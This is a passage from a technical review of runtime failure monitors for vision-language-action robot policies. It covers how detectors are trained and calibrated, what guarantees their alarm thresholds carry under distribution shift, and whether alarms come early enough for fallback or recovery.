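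Other researchers disagree about which steps a detector should learn from. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, train on the steps before the failure and discard the later ones. They argue that the later steps teach a detector to recognize attempts that have already failed rather than attempts that are about to fail. On unseen tasks, their detector improved a measure of early detection by up to 30% over the strongest trained baseline. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, instead leave out the steps before the failure begins, because the policy may still be acting as it would in a success. The choice probably depends on whether the operator wants an early warning or a reliable sign that something has gone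 wrong.

### Trained detectors against OOD detectors

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* compares the method with SAFE and five OOD detectors. On VLABench, a simulated benchmark, π0.5 succeeded in 40.3% of attempts. On a real arm, it succeeded in 61% of attempts at four tasks with cubes and 64% at four kitchen tasks. Each cell gives balanced accuracy in percent, first on seen tasks and then on unseen tasks.

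| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, VLABench | π0.5, real cubes | π0.5, real kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 67 / 51 | 79 / 63 | 64 / 61 | 68 / 68 | 78 / 63 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76 / 64 | 58 / 62 | 54 / 70 | 67 / 66 | 69 / 64 |
| PCA-kmeans | 53 / 49 | 59 / 46 | 64 / 62 | 53 / 47 | 54 / 57 |
| RND | 53 / 51 | 71 / 52 | 63 / 55 | 52 / 55 | 68 / 62 |
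| logpZO | 66 / 55 | 79 / 68 | 62 / 67 | 70 / 66 | 90 / 84 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 67 / 69 | 77 / 61 | 63 / 48 | 72 / 71 | 85 / 60 |
| SAFE-MLP | 82 / 78 | 87 / 80 | 79 / 64 | 99 / 80 | 78 / 88 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 85 / 83 | 89 / 89 | 86 / 71 | 97 / 91 | 97 / 97 |

On seen tasks, Hide-and-Seek beat the best OOD detector by 7 to 27 points. On unseen tasks, it led by 13 to 23 points in four of the five settings, but by only one point in VLABench. On VLABench's unseen tasks, nearest-neighbour distance and logpZO did better than SAFE-MLP, and SAFE-LSTM was no better than guessing. So training on failures helps most on seen tasks, and its benefit on unseen tasks depends heavily on the detector and the benchmark.

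The real-robot results are encouraging but come from small samples. Each unseen test had 40 rollouts of one task, with about 15 failures, and the researchers averaged three such tests. The unseen tasks could also be very similar to the seen ones, such as placing a yellow cube in a container after training on a green one. Gu and colleagues' more varied real tasks may be closer to what a general-purpose robot would encounter, and SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC on them was only 64%.

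*ActProbe* (2026) trains on the actions the policy outputs, so it can work without access to the policy's internal features. It led the other detectors by 9% in early-detection ROC-AUC on unseen tasks and predicted failures in real picking tasks it was not trained on.

### The OOD detectors also had failures to learn from

Neither comparison with OOD detectors tests what happens without failure data. To make the contest fairer, both teams gave the OOD detectors the failed rollouts too. A distance detector, for instance, used the score

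$$s_t=d(e_t,\text{successes})-d(e_t,\text{failures})$$

Scoring an input by its distance from successes minus its distance from failures might help on seen tasks, but the score can be misleading on new ones. Suppose the features are single numbers, with successes at 0 and failures at 10. A new task with features near 100 scores about $100-90=10$, the same as a typical failure. One with features near −100 scores about $100-110=-10$, the same as a typical success. The score depends on the direction in which the new task differs, even if the robot does equally well on both tasks. An ordinary OOD detector would flag both tasks.

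The action-based detectors in the Hide-and-Seek comparison needed no failed rollouts. STAC's balanced accuracy ranged from 49% to 67% across the three simulated settings, and action-chunk entropy's from 59% to 67%. Hide-and-Seek also beat a general vision-language model that judged the video, by 84% to 71% with OpenVLA. These results are more direct evidence for training on failures, although STAC sampled only 10 plans per step, compared with 256 in Agia's version.

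The tests on unseen tasks also do not fully answer Xu and colleagues' objection about new kinds of failure. Both papers test on tasks left out of training, but a policy may fail at a new task in much the same way as at an old one. In LIBERO, for instance, π0-FAST mostly failed because its actions became unstable and the arm moved out of the camera's view. A better test would train a detector on dropped objects and check whether it detects a robot putting the right object in the wrong place.

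### What the failures cost

Labelling whole rollouts takes fairly little work. For each of the two groups of real tasks, Hide-and-Seek trained on 72 rollouts, including roughly 27 failures, all from the policy's ordinary attempts. In the earlier project that Xu and colleagues cite as too resource-intensive to scale, the 2,000 or so trajectories took about two hours because the robot could reset the scene itself. But a robot that spills sauce or breaks plates needs someone to clean up after each failure.

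Failures also take more attempts to collect as the policy improves. A robot that fails in 39% of its attempts produces 30 failures in about 77 attempts, but one that fails in 1% needs about 3,000. A new version of the policy may need a new detector. Gu and colleagues trained separate detectors for two versions of the same policy because the versions had different internal features.

However, even a detector trained only on successes needs failures for testing. Agia notes that a guarantee on the detection rate would require both successful and failed rollouts. To be 95% sure that a detector catches more than 90% of failures, an operator must test it on at least 29 failures and see it catch them all, since a detector with a 90% rate has about a 5% chance of doing so. Hide-and-Seek used about that many failures for training on each group of real tasks, so training only on successes reduces the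 number of failures to collect by less than it seems to, although a detector trained on failures would need separate ones for testing.

### Can simulated failures replace real ones?

A simulator can produce thousands of failures without breaking anything, and it can label the outcomes. Gupta and colleagues, for example, used reachability analysis to find failures of their taxiing aircraft. But Gu and colleagues say it is unclear whether SAFE would transfer from simulation to a real robot, and Hide-and-Seek was trained on real rollouts for its real-robot tests.

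A detector trained on simulated failures may have difficulty on a real robot. In LIBERO, π0-FAST's failures shared a region of the feature space, but on the real arm its successes and failures were not visibly separate. Failures also differ between policies in the same simulator. OpenVLA froze, for example, while π0-FAST made unstable movements, so an engineer would probably have to simulate the exact policy that the robot will use. If the simulator's friction is wrong, the plate may stay in the simulated gripper when it would slip from the real one.

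Simulation is most needed for failures that are too dangerous to stage, such as a collision with a person. For dropped cubes and missed grasps, collecting a few dozen real failures may be easier than getting a simulator to reproduce them accurately.

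## Do alarm thresholds hold when conditions change?

Every detector needs a threshold for raising an alarm, whether or not it learns from failures. Most of the robot studies so far set this threshold using conformal prediction on successful rollouts, which limits false alarms as long as new runs resemble those rollouts. That condition no longer holds when a robot moves to another kitchen or wears out.

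### What the guarantee covers

The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. If it holds and the new run succeeds, the chance of an alarm at any point during that run is at most α. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), which introduced Sentinel, states that the guarantee does not cover missed failures or false alarms on successful runs in unfamiliar conditions. A monitor that raised an alarm on 5% of runs chosen at random would satisfy a 5% bound but miss 95% of failures.

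The bound is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, but they have only one. With the threshold at the highest of 19 peaks, the false-alarm rate averages 5% over many such sets. For a particular set, it exceeds 10% if all 19 peaks happened to come from the lowest 90% of possible peaks, which has a probability of

$$0.9^{19}\approx 0.14$$

By the same calculation, the rate exceeds 5% in 38% of such sets. To be 95% sure that the rate is at most 5%, engineers would need to take the highest peak from 59 runs.

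With 10 runs, the bound of 1 in 11 also holds only on average, and there is an 11% chance that the actual rate is above 20%. For a 5% bound with so few runs, the formula gives an infinite threshold, so the monitor would never raise an alarm.

Robot studies do not always have enough runs to support their target false-alarm rate. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% on their real robot, but they set the widths of their thresholds from only 12 to 23 successes, depending on the setting. With 12 runs, the lowest rate they could support is 1 in 13, or 7.7%. They also found that changing the target rate α between 1% and 10% had little effect on the real tasks, because with so few runs many values of α select the same peak.

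*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the formula's correction for small samples and therefore calls its false-alarm level approximate. The omission hardly matters with 100 runs. But with 10 runs and a target of 10%, setting the threshold at the ninth-lowest peak instead of the tenth gives an expected false-alarm rate of 2 in 11, or 18%.

### Covering a whole rollout

The rank argument works because each run contributes a single number, its highest score. It fails if engineers calibrate on single steps and then check every step of a run. Suppose 5% of the steps in successful runs exceed the threshold. If the steps were independent, a successful run of 50 steps would raise at least one false alarm with probability

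$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$$

Neighbouring steps usually have similar scores, so the real chance of a false alarm during a run is probably lower than if steps were independent, but it cannot be calculated from the per-step rate alone. Engineers could limit the false-alarm rate at each step to 0.1%, which keeps the rate for the whole run below 5%, but that requires 999 calibration runs.

A constant threshold on the highest score is valid but can miss anomalies. Suppose scores in successful runs stay below 3 while the arm approaches an object and rise to nearly 11 while it grips. A constant threshold has to be about 11, so a score of 6 during the approach raises no alarm. A threshold that varies over the rollout can be 3 during the approach and 11 during the grip.

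To build one, Xu and colleagues split the successful rollouts into two groups. One group gives the average score $\mu_t$ at each step $t$ and a scale $s_t$, which can be larger where scores vary more. For each rollout $j$ in the other group, they find the largest excess over the average:

$$D_j=\max_t \frac{\text{score}^{\,j}_t-\mu_t}{s_t}$$

They then choose $h$ from these values in the same way as a constant threshold, and the alarm threshold at step $t$ is

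$$\eta_t=\mu_t+h\,s_t$$

A new successful rollout crosses this threshold at some step only if its largest excess is above $h$. This again reduces each rollout to a single number, so the false-alarm bound covers all its steps together. The two groups have to be separate because a rollout tends to lie closer to an average that includes it.

When Xu and colleagues gave STAC a threshold of this kind, alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings. On the nut task, the average alarm time fell from 352 steps to 119. But weighted accuracy rose in five settings and fell in three. Varying thresholds also depend on runs proceeding at a similar pace. If a slow robot is still gripping when the threshold has dropped back to 3, it triggers a false alarm.

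### Thresholds in changed surroundings

In Xu and colleagues' simulations, thresholds set on ordinary runs still worked after the camera moved, but on the real robot they often failed when conditions changed. When the towel was crumpled or a new colour, most detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Many of these successful runs were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest they should perhaps count as failures.

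Calibrating on successes from each changed setting helped, but the operator has to recognise the new setting and collect successes there. With the green towel, one policy cleaned up the spill in about 45% of its attempts, so collecting 19 successes would take about 42 attempts.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) recommends recalculating alarm thresholds during long deployments to account for gradual changes such as hardware wear, sensor drift and shifts in operator behavior.

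### SAFECAST: calibrating on altered scenes

A change in conditions can also make a monitor raise too few alarms. *SAFECAST*, from August 2026, tested a SAFE detector on a real arm controlled by π0, with new objects, clutter, and different lighting and starting poses. The detector's threshold was set on ordinary runs to allow 10% false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.17. It caught only about one failure in ten, unless its alarms were less accurate than random ones.

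The proposed remedy adds "contrast sets" to the detector's data. These are rollouts of the same tasks with a small change that doesn't affect the goal. A visual change might put a plush toy beside the cube the robot should pick up. A language change might reword "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" as "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". The researchers run the policy again under each change, because its actions and internal features may differ.

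They added these rollouts to the detector's training data, its calibration data, or both. The table shows F1 averaged over target false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%.

| Detector | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Altered runs in training | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
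| Altered runs in calibration | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Altered runs in both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Altered runs raised F1 mainly when the detector trained on them. New calibration data alone made little difference, so a misplaced threshold was only part of the problem. Few operators would accept a target above 10%, and at 10% the detector that used altered runs only for training did best on the real arm. With π0, its F1 was 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the full method. This may be because successful runs in altered scenes have higher scores, so calibrating on them raises the threshold and lets more failures through.

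On the real arm with π0, no detector had a higher F1 score than a rule that always predicts failure. That rule scores well on F1 when failures are common, as they were here, but it would make the robot useless by stopping it in every run. *SAFECAST* also reports the area under the curve of true against false alarms. On this measure, the full method did best in all four settings, though its lead over SAFE with OpenVLA was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The area appears to cover only the part of the curve that the tested thresholds reached, so a score of 0.5 does not correspond to random guessing.

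OpenVLA's best F1 was 0.92 with visual changes alone and 0.96 with visual and language changes combined. The combination also gave the best F1 with π0, but the area fell from 0.47 to 0.28. Adding more variety, such as coloured tabletops, dim lighting and passive-voice instructions, generally gave worse results than the original distractor objects and paraphrases.

*SAFECAST* also tested whether a detector can be trained in simulation, with real runs used only to set its threshold. With π0 on the real arm, this gave an F1 of 0.52 and an area of 0.41, compared with 0.48 and 0.23 for a detector that used only real data. This is encouraging because simulated rollouts are much cheaper to collect. However, the full method reached an F1 of 0.54 in the main test with real data alone, so the F1 advantage may depend on which real-data detector is used for comparison.

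According to the paper, altered runs do not restore the formal guarantee, and performance may still drop under changes the contrast sets do not cover. Even if deployment had the same mix of scenes as the calibration data, the bound would apply only to the average over that mix, not to each type of scene. With equal numbers of successes in ordinary and altered scenes, a 10% overall false-alarm rate could mean 2% in the ordinary scenes and 18% in the altered ones.

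### Bounds on missed failures

With examples of failure, the same rank argument can also limit missed alarms. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tune a warning system so that less than a share ε of unsafe situations occur without an alert, using as few as 1/ε data points. For a monitor that scores rollouts, engineers could set the alarm threshold at the lowest peak score among 19 failed runs. A new failure from the same conditions would then stay below the threshold at most 5% of the time.

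This bound does not limit false alarms. Suppose the lowest peak among the failures is 6 and the highest among the successes is 8. Limiting missed failures then requires a threshold of at most 6, while limiting false alarms requires at least 8, so no single threshold does both. Luo and colleagues report few false alarms when applying their method to a driver warning system and to robotic grasping.

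Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, bound both kinds of error. They run a fixed policy in many environments, record where it fails, and train a network to predict failure from the camera images. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits a model's error on new cases using its error on the training cases. Training gives a probability distribution $P$ over networks, from which the robot draws one. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training environments,

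$$\text{error}\le \widehat{\text{error}}+\sqrt{\frac{D_{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $\widehat{\text{error}}$ is the error on the $N$ training environments, and $P_0$ is a starting distribution that Farid and colleagues learn from separate data. The divergence $D_{KL}$ grows as training moves $P$ further from $P_0$.

The method needs a lot of data. If $\delta=0.01$ and training does not move the distribution at all, the square-root term adds 2.2 percentage points to the error bound with 10,000 environments and almost 20 with 100. Conformal bounds need far fewer runs, but they hold only on average over calibration sets. In a simple example from Farid and colleagues, conformal predictors met a 5% bound on average, but many individual predictors exceeded it.

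The method was tested on a drone that avoids obstacles and a robot arm that picks up mugs. The error is the share of all runs with either a missed failure or a false alarm.

| Test | Policy's failure rate, simulation | Bound on error | Error, simulation | Error, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
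| Mugs, best policy | 12% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Mugs, middle policy | 22% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Mugs, worst policy | 49% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The drone's monitor caught all 11 failures in the real tests. The middle mug policy's rate was 13.3%, slightly above its bound, but with 30 trials the excess could easily be chance.

A monitor that never raised an alarm would miss every failure of the best mug policy, yet its error would be only 12%. Farid and colleagues therefore also derive separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms, so engineers can give more weight to whichever matters more.

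These bounds also no longer hold when conditions change, because they assume that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. Farid and colleagues trained in simulation, using motions recorded from the real drone to make it more realistic. Even in the real flights, a computer generated the drone's depth images from obstacle positions measured by a motion-capture system, so the flights did not test whether the bound holds with the errors of a real depth camera.

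### Detecting that conditions have changed

An expired guarantee is less dangerous if the operator learns that it has expired. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a way to test exchangeability while new data arrive. For each new run, let $p$ be the share of runs so far with a score at least as high. If nothing has changed, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test bets against this, starting with a capital of 1:

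$$S_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f(p_i)$$

The function $f$ must average 1 over the interval $[0, 1]$, so the capital does not grow on average unless conditions change. Statisticians call such a fair game a martingale. According to *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024), the chance that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ without a shift is at most $\alpha$, no matter how often one checks.

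A simple bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 when a new score falls in the upper half of a long record of ordinary runs, and by 0.5 otherwise. If a change puts 90% of new scores in the upper half, the capital typically reaches 100 after about 16 runs, which is enough for a 1% false-alarm rate. If it puts only 60% there, the capital tends to shrink and the test will probably miss the change. With factors of 1.2 and 0.8, the test would detect this smaller change, but only after about 230 runs.

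Consecutive camera frames depend too much on each other for this test, so *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) treats each complete episode as one data point. If the episodes are exchangeable when nothing has changed, the chance of ever giving a false warning stays below a chosen limit, however correlated the frames within an episode are.

Episodes can also depend on each other, for example when a robot washes plates all morning and folds towels all afternoon. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) partly solves this by comparing each example only with others that have the same label. In English text, "q" is nearly always followed by "u", but the handwritten shapes of the letter "a" may still be exchangeable among themselves. A robot could similarly compare plate-washing runs only with each other. This handles dependence in the order of the tasks, but not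 a fault or a period of bad lighting that affects several runs in a row.

These tests need several runs, so they can show an operator that recalibration is needed, but they cannot prevent a failure in the current run, such as a plate slipping. They also do not identify the cause. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) points out that a test on the inputs alone cannot distinguish between different underlying problems. Anomaly detectors also cannot stop every deliberate attack. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Perception-Based Controllers Against Attacks*, show that for some unstable systems an attacker can cause unsafe behaviour without triggering any anomaly detector.

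### Choosing a threshold for an unknown threat

Engineers could instead try to choose a threshold that will hold under changes they have not yet seen. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested this with image classifiers. They paired each of 24 monitors with each of nine threats, which included new classes, blurred or brightened images and adversarial attacks. For each of the 216 pairs, they chose the threshold using one of four sets of images: ordinary images alone, or ordinary images plus examples of the tested threat, of the other eight threats, or of all nine.

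Thresholds worked best when engineers knew the threat and set them using only ordinary images and examples of that threat. Adding examples of the other eight threats made the thresholds worse. When engineers didn't know the threat, ordinary images alone were the better choice. The other threats were too varied to help. Some altered images had unusual scores even though the network classified them correctly, while some attacks caused errors but produced normal-looking scores.

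How engineers choose the threshold also matters. Dang and colleagues got better results on ordinary images by maximising the geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates,

$$\sqrt{\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}}$$

than with the common rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions. This requires some of the network's errors on ordinary images, so that engineers can weigh missed errors against false alarms. For a robot, it would require failed rollouts in ordinary conditions.

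Dang and colleagues suggested that examples closer to the expected threat might work better than random ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) gives this some support for robots, since a few distractors and paraphrases helped and a wider mixture generally did not. Other robot studies from 2026, including *Robot-WATCHDOG* and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, still calibrate only on successful runs in normal conditions.

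## Does the alarm come early enough for a safe response?

An accurate alarm is useless if it comes too late for the robot to avoid harm. The robot has to capture an image, compute a score, choose a response and carry it out before the harm occurs.

### A stopping example

Suppose a wheeled delivery robot drives at speed $v$ and brakes at a constant rate $a$. Between the moment a hazard appears and the moment the robot stands still, it travels

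$$d=v\,(t_{\text{wait}}+t_{\text{sense}}+t_{\text{monitor}})+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $t_{\text{wait}}$ is the time until the next check, $t_{\text{sense}}$ is the camera's delay, and $t_{\text{monitor}}$ is the time needed to compute the score.

Suppose a robot drives at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and has a camera delay of 0.05 seconds. Its monitor uses velocity-field disagreement (VFD) with two copies of SmolVLA, for which Römer and colleagues measured 0.26 seconds for the policy and the monitor together. The robot travels 0.62 metres during these delays and 1 metre while braking, or 1.62 metres in total.

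However, their robot arm planned only about once a second, and the monitor checks only when the policy plans. If the delivery robot does the same and the hazard appears just after a check, the robot can travel another 2 metres before the next one, bringing the total to 3.62 metres. A monitor that took 3 milliseconds instead of 89 would save only 17 centimetres, while planning twice a second would save a metre. If the monitor needs several high scores in a row before it raises an alarm, each extra planning step adds another 2 metres.

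Driving more slowly helps most. At 1 metre per second, the worst-case stopping distance falls from 3.62 metres to 1.56 metres. If the camera can't make out the hazard until it is 3 metres away, the robot has to stay below about 1.7 metres per second to stop in time.

Robot arms can have even less time. A plate that slips from a height of 80 centimetres hits the floor after 0.4 seconds, so a monitor that checks once a second will usually be too late. It would have to detect the poor grip before the plate slips.

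### Early alarms and accurate alarms

Römer and colleagues report a detection time for each monitor, which is the step of the first alarm divided by the length of the task's longest rollout. They average it only over the failures that the monitor caught. These are the results for changed camera views in LIBERO-Plus:

| Monitor | Detection time | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Timestep-wise accuracy |
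|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.08 | 100% | 22% | 57% |
| logpZO | 0.15 | 99% | 32% | 58% |
| STAC | 0.32 | 72% | 63% | 56% |
| VFD | 0.37 | 90% | 54% | 56% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.50 | 73% | 74% | 56% |

The two OOD detectors, RND and logpZO, raised the earliest alarms but also the most false alarms. The camera is in a new position from the first image onward, so many of their alarms probably reflect the new view rather than a mistake by the robot. A monitor that always raised an alarm on the first image would catch every failure with a detection time of zero. Römer and colleagues therefore rank detection times only for monitors whose true positive and true negative rates are both at least 40%, which excludes both OOD detectors here.

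Detection time also doesn't measure how long the robot had left to respond. In a task whose longest rollout takes 520 steps, VFD's average alarm would come at about step 192. That is too late if the robot dropped the bowl at step 150, but early enough if the drop would have come at step 400. To measure the time left, someone would have to mark the last moment when a response could still have prevented the harm.

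If DT is the detection time of a caught failure, $N_{\text{fail}}$ the number of failed rollouts and TNR the true negative rate, timestep-wise accuracy equals

$$\frac12\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{caught}}(1-\text{DT})+\text{TNR}\right)$$

By timestep-wise accuracy, the five monitors are practically tied under changed camera views. Of the top two monitors on the real robot, VFD had the higher balanced accuracy, but logpZO had the higher timestep-wise accuracy, at 64% to VFD's 58%. The average detection time was 0.14 for logpZO and 0.51 for VFD. In the longest real tasks, these times correspond to roughly 5 and 17 seconds. An operator might use logpZO's early but unreliable alarm to slow the robot, and wait for a more reliable one before stopping it.

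Some alarms are late by design. In simulation, *RePO-VLA* (2026) declares a failure only when an attempt has lasted longer than the longest successful one. This rule catches robots that stall or repeat themselves without hitting anything. The delay is harmless when collecting training data in simulation, but it would make the rule a poor safety alarm for a robot working near people.

### Keeping a safe way out at every step

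The stopping example assumes that braking is safe. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* considers a delivery drone that navigates by camera. Landing immediately might put it on a busy road. Once the camera's estimates become unreliable, it may be too late to look for a better plan, so the paper's planner prepares a safe response before any alarm.

Engineers first specify which measurements stay accurate when the learned perception fails. The simulated drone can still measure its orientation and velocity, but not its position. Engineers then define a recovery set of states in which the robot can stay safe using only those measurements. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a state, because it can stay there without vision.

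At every time step, the method then works as follows:

1. The planner takes the position estimated from the camera and assumes that its error is within a fixed bound.
2. It computes a plan for the task and a fallback plan that uses only the reliable measurements. The fallback has to avoid all hazards and reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, whatever the wind and the perception errors do within their bounds.
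3. Both plans must begin with the same action, and the robot carries out that action.
4. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the robot follows the rest of the fallback plan. Otherwise, the planner computes two new plans.

Because of the shared first action, every move the robot makes for its task is also the start of a plan that ends safely.

In one simulation, the drone had to cross a two-metre strip of unsafe ground. The planner kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed the drone, and sent it across only after finding a plan that could reach the far side. With a simpler planner that looked for a fallback only after the camera had failed, the drone crash-landed on the strip. In another simulation, the camera failed 1.5 seconds into a landing. The drone with a prepared fallback climbed away, while one without crashed.

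The drone simulations used a perfect monitor, which raised an alarm as soon as the perception error exceeded its bound. The safety proof also requires an alarm by that step. The planner saves the time needed to find a response, but the monitor has almost no time to detect the error. A monitor that waits for three high scores in a row could easily miss this deadline.

In the paper, researchers tested an imperfect monitor on an aircraft taxiing in a flight simulator. The perception network's 40,000 training images came from clear mornings, but in the test the weather could turn to rain or snow during a run. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error as its score, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. To set the threshold, the researchers recorded the score at the first excessive perception error in each of 100 calibration runs. Like Luo and colleagues' bound on missed failures,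 this calibration method needs examples of such errors.

With the limit on missed errors set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would have left it without the fallback, so fewer than a fifth of the stops were unnecessary. Most of the unnecessary stops probably followed real perception errors that would not have taken the aircraft off the runway, because the monitor rarely raised an alarm when the perception error stayed within its bound. The calibration and test runs had the same mix of weather, as the guarantee requires.

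### Avoiding states that a world model does not know

This kind of planning needs equations for how the robot and its surroundings move, which are hard to write for an arm pulling a block out of a tower. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) instead learn a world model from recordings. Their safety filter checks each action a policy or human operator proposes and replaces any that could lead to a failure.

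The world model compresses the camera images into a representation $z$ and predicts the next representation $z'$ for any action $a$. A classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on labelled recordings, is negative when the scene contains a failure, such as a fallen block. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, the filter's safety value is

$$V(z)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\big\}$$

$V(z)$ is the worst classifier score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A negative $V$ means that, according to the world model, no sequence of actions can prevent a failure, whereas Gupta and colleagues' tube showed whether one particular controller would fail. The filter allows a proposed action if the predicted $V(z')$ stays above a small margin, and otherwise carries out the action with the highest value. If the predictions are right, the filter intervenes while there is still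 a safe action left.

The world model's predictions can be badly wrong in situations the training data did not cover. In one example, a simulated car enters a forbidden area that no training run had entered. The model predicts the car will jump out of the area to a safe place, so the filter lets it continue.

Seo and colleagues therefore treat uncertain predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict $z'$ and calculate the epistemic uncertainty $u$ from their disagreement, in much the same way as for copies of a policy. Conformal prediction on familiar runs sets a threshold $\epsilon$, and the new classifier score is

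$$\tilde\ell=\min\big\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Suppose the classifier finds nothing wrong and gives a score of 0.5, with $\kappa=1$, $\epsilon=1$ and $u=1.4$. The new score is −0.4, which counts as a failure. Because $V$ takes later steps into account, the filter can steer away several steps before the robot reaches an unfamiliar state. An ordinary OOD detector would raise an alarm only once the robot was there.

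They tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull out the middle block of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions:

| What the filter avoids | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and high epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
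| Known failures and high total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter with epistemic uncertainty halved the failure rate but replaced more than a third of the actions. The version in the last row used a cruder measure that doesn't separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness in the task. It had slightly fewer failures, but so many attempts ran out of time that the robot succeeded less often than without a filter.

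The threshold matters here too. In tests with the simulated car, raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, with a world model trained on 720 recordings, 90 of which showed a failure. They replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower fell less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with one that avoided only known failures.

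The method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and encounters no unexpected disturbances or visual distractions. A robot switched on in a new kitchen might have no familiar state to return to. Seo and colleagues recommend a separate monitor to detect when the whole system has low confidence.

### Trying again after a mistake

Some mistakes do no lasting harm, so even a late alarm can be useful if the robot can try again. Policies sometimes recover without an alarm. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports that, in tests on a real low-cost arm, π0.5 recovered unaided in 31% of the cases where recovery was possible, Wall-X in 21%, ACT in 6% and SmolVLA in 3%. The samples were small, and ACT's 6% represents 2 recoveries in 31 cases. An alarm at the first mistake would therefore interrupt some robots that were about to recover, but most would need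 help.

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) provides this help without retraining the policy. Its monitor is a small failure classifier similar to SAFE. When the predicted probability of failure is high enough, the arm retraces its recent movements, and the policy tries again from there. Landeg and Tambe chose high thresholds, between 0.90 and 0.99, which avoids many false alarms but tends to delay the correct ones.

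On LIBERO-Long, this raised success from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. The unassisted policies had the same time limit, so extra time does not explain the gains. Landeg and Tambe chose the settings using three of their five random seeds. On the other two seeds, the gains for SmolVLA and π0-FAST were about the same, but π0.5 gained only 0.7 percentage points.

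False alarms can cancel the benefit. If a policy succeeds in a share $S$ of attempts and fails in a share $F$, and the retries rescue a share $c$ of the failures but spoil a share $b$ of the successes, the success rate changes by

$$cF-bS$$

Suppose the retries rescue 30% of failures and spoil 5% of successes. A policy that succeeds 61% of the time then gains 8.7 percentage points, but one that succeeds 99.2% of the time, as π0.5 did on one of the easier sets of tasks, loses 4.7. At that level, spoiling just 1% of successes would lose about 0.99 points, while rescuing every failure would gain only 0.8.

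Retracing the arm's path doesn't put a displaced object back, and the arm may push it further on the way. Other systems offer a choice of responses. Between action chunks, *ForkCast* (2026) decides whether to continue or make a repair, and which repair to use, since a hidden object may call for a new camera view and a displaced one for a different arm movement. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged and gives it a more suitable visual guide after a failure. *ReCoVLA* (2026) trains separate recovery policies for types of failure found in simulation. If the type of failure is unknown, the original policy continues, so the robot gets no help with failures its engineers did not anticipate.

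### When stopping is unsafe

A car that drives at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay needs 15 metres to stop. If it brakes in response to an alarm in the last 15 metres before a 20-metre-wide junction, or in the first 5 metres inside it, it will stop in the junction. The car covers those 20 metres in two seconds, and during that time it may be safer to continue across than to brake. Elhafsi and colleagues' simulated car stopped in the middle of an intersection when it misread its surroundings.

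As with the recovery sets in the drone example, the car could treat the road before and after the junction as safe places to stop, and enter only if it has a plan for reaching the far side without the sensor that might fail. This is more demanding than braking after every alarm, because the car needs another way to avoid traffic while it crosses. The taxiing simulation avoided this problem because its only limit on position was the edge of the runway, so a stopped aircraft counted as safe, although on a busy runway it could be in another plane's way.

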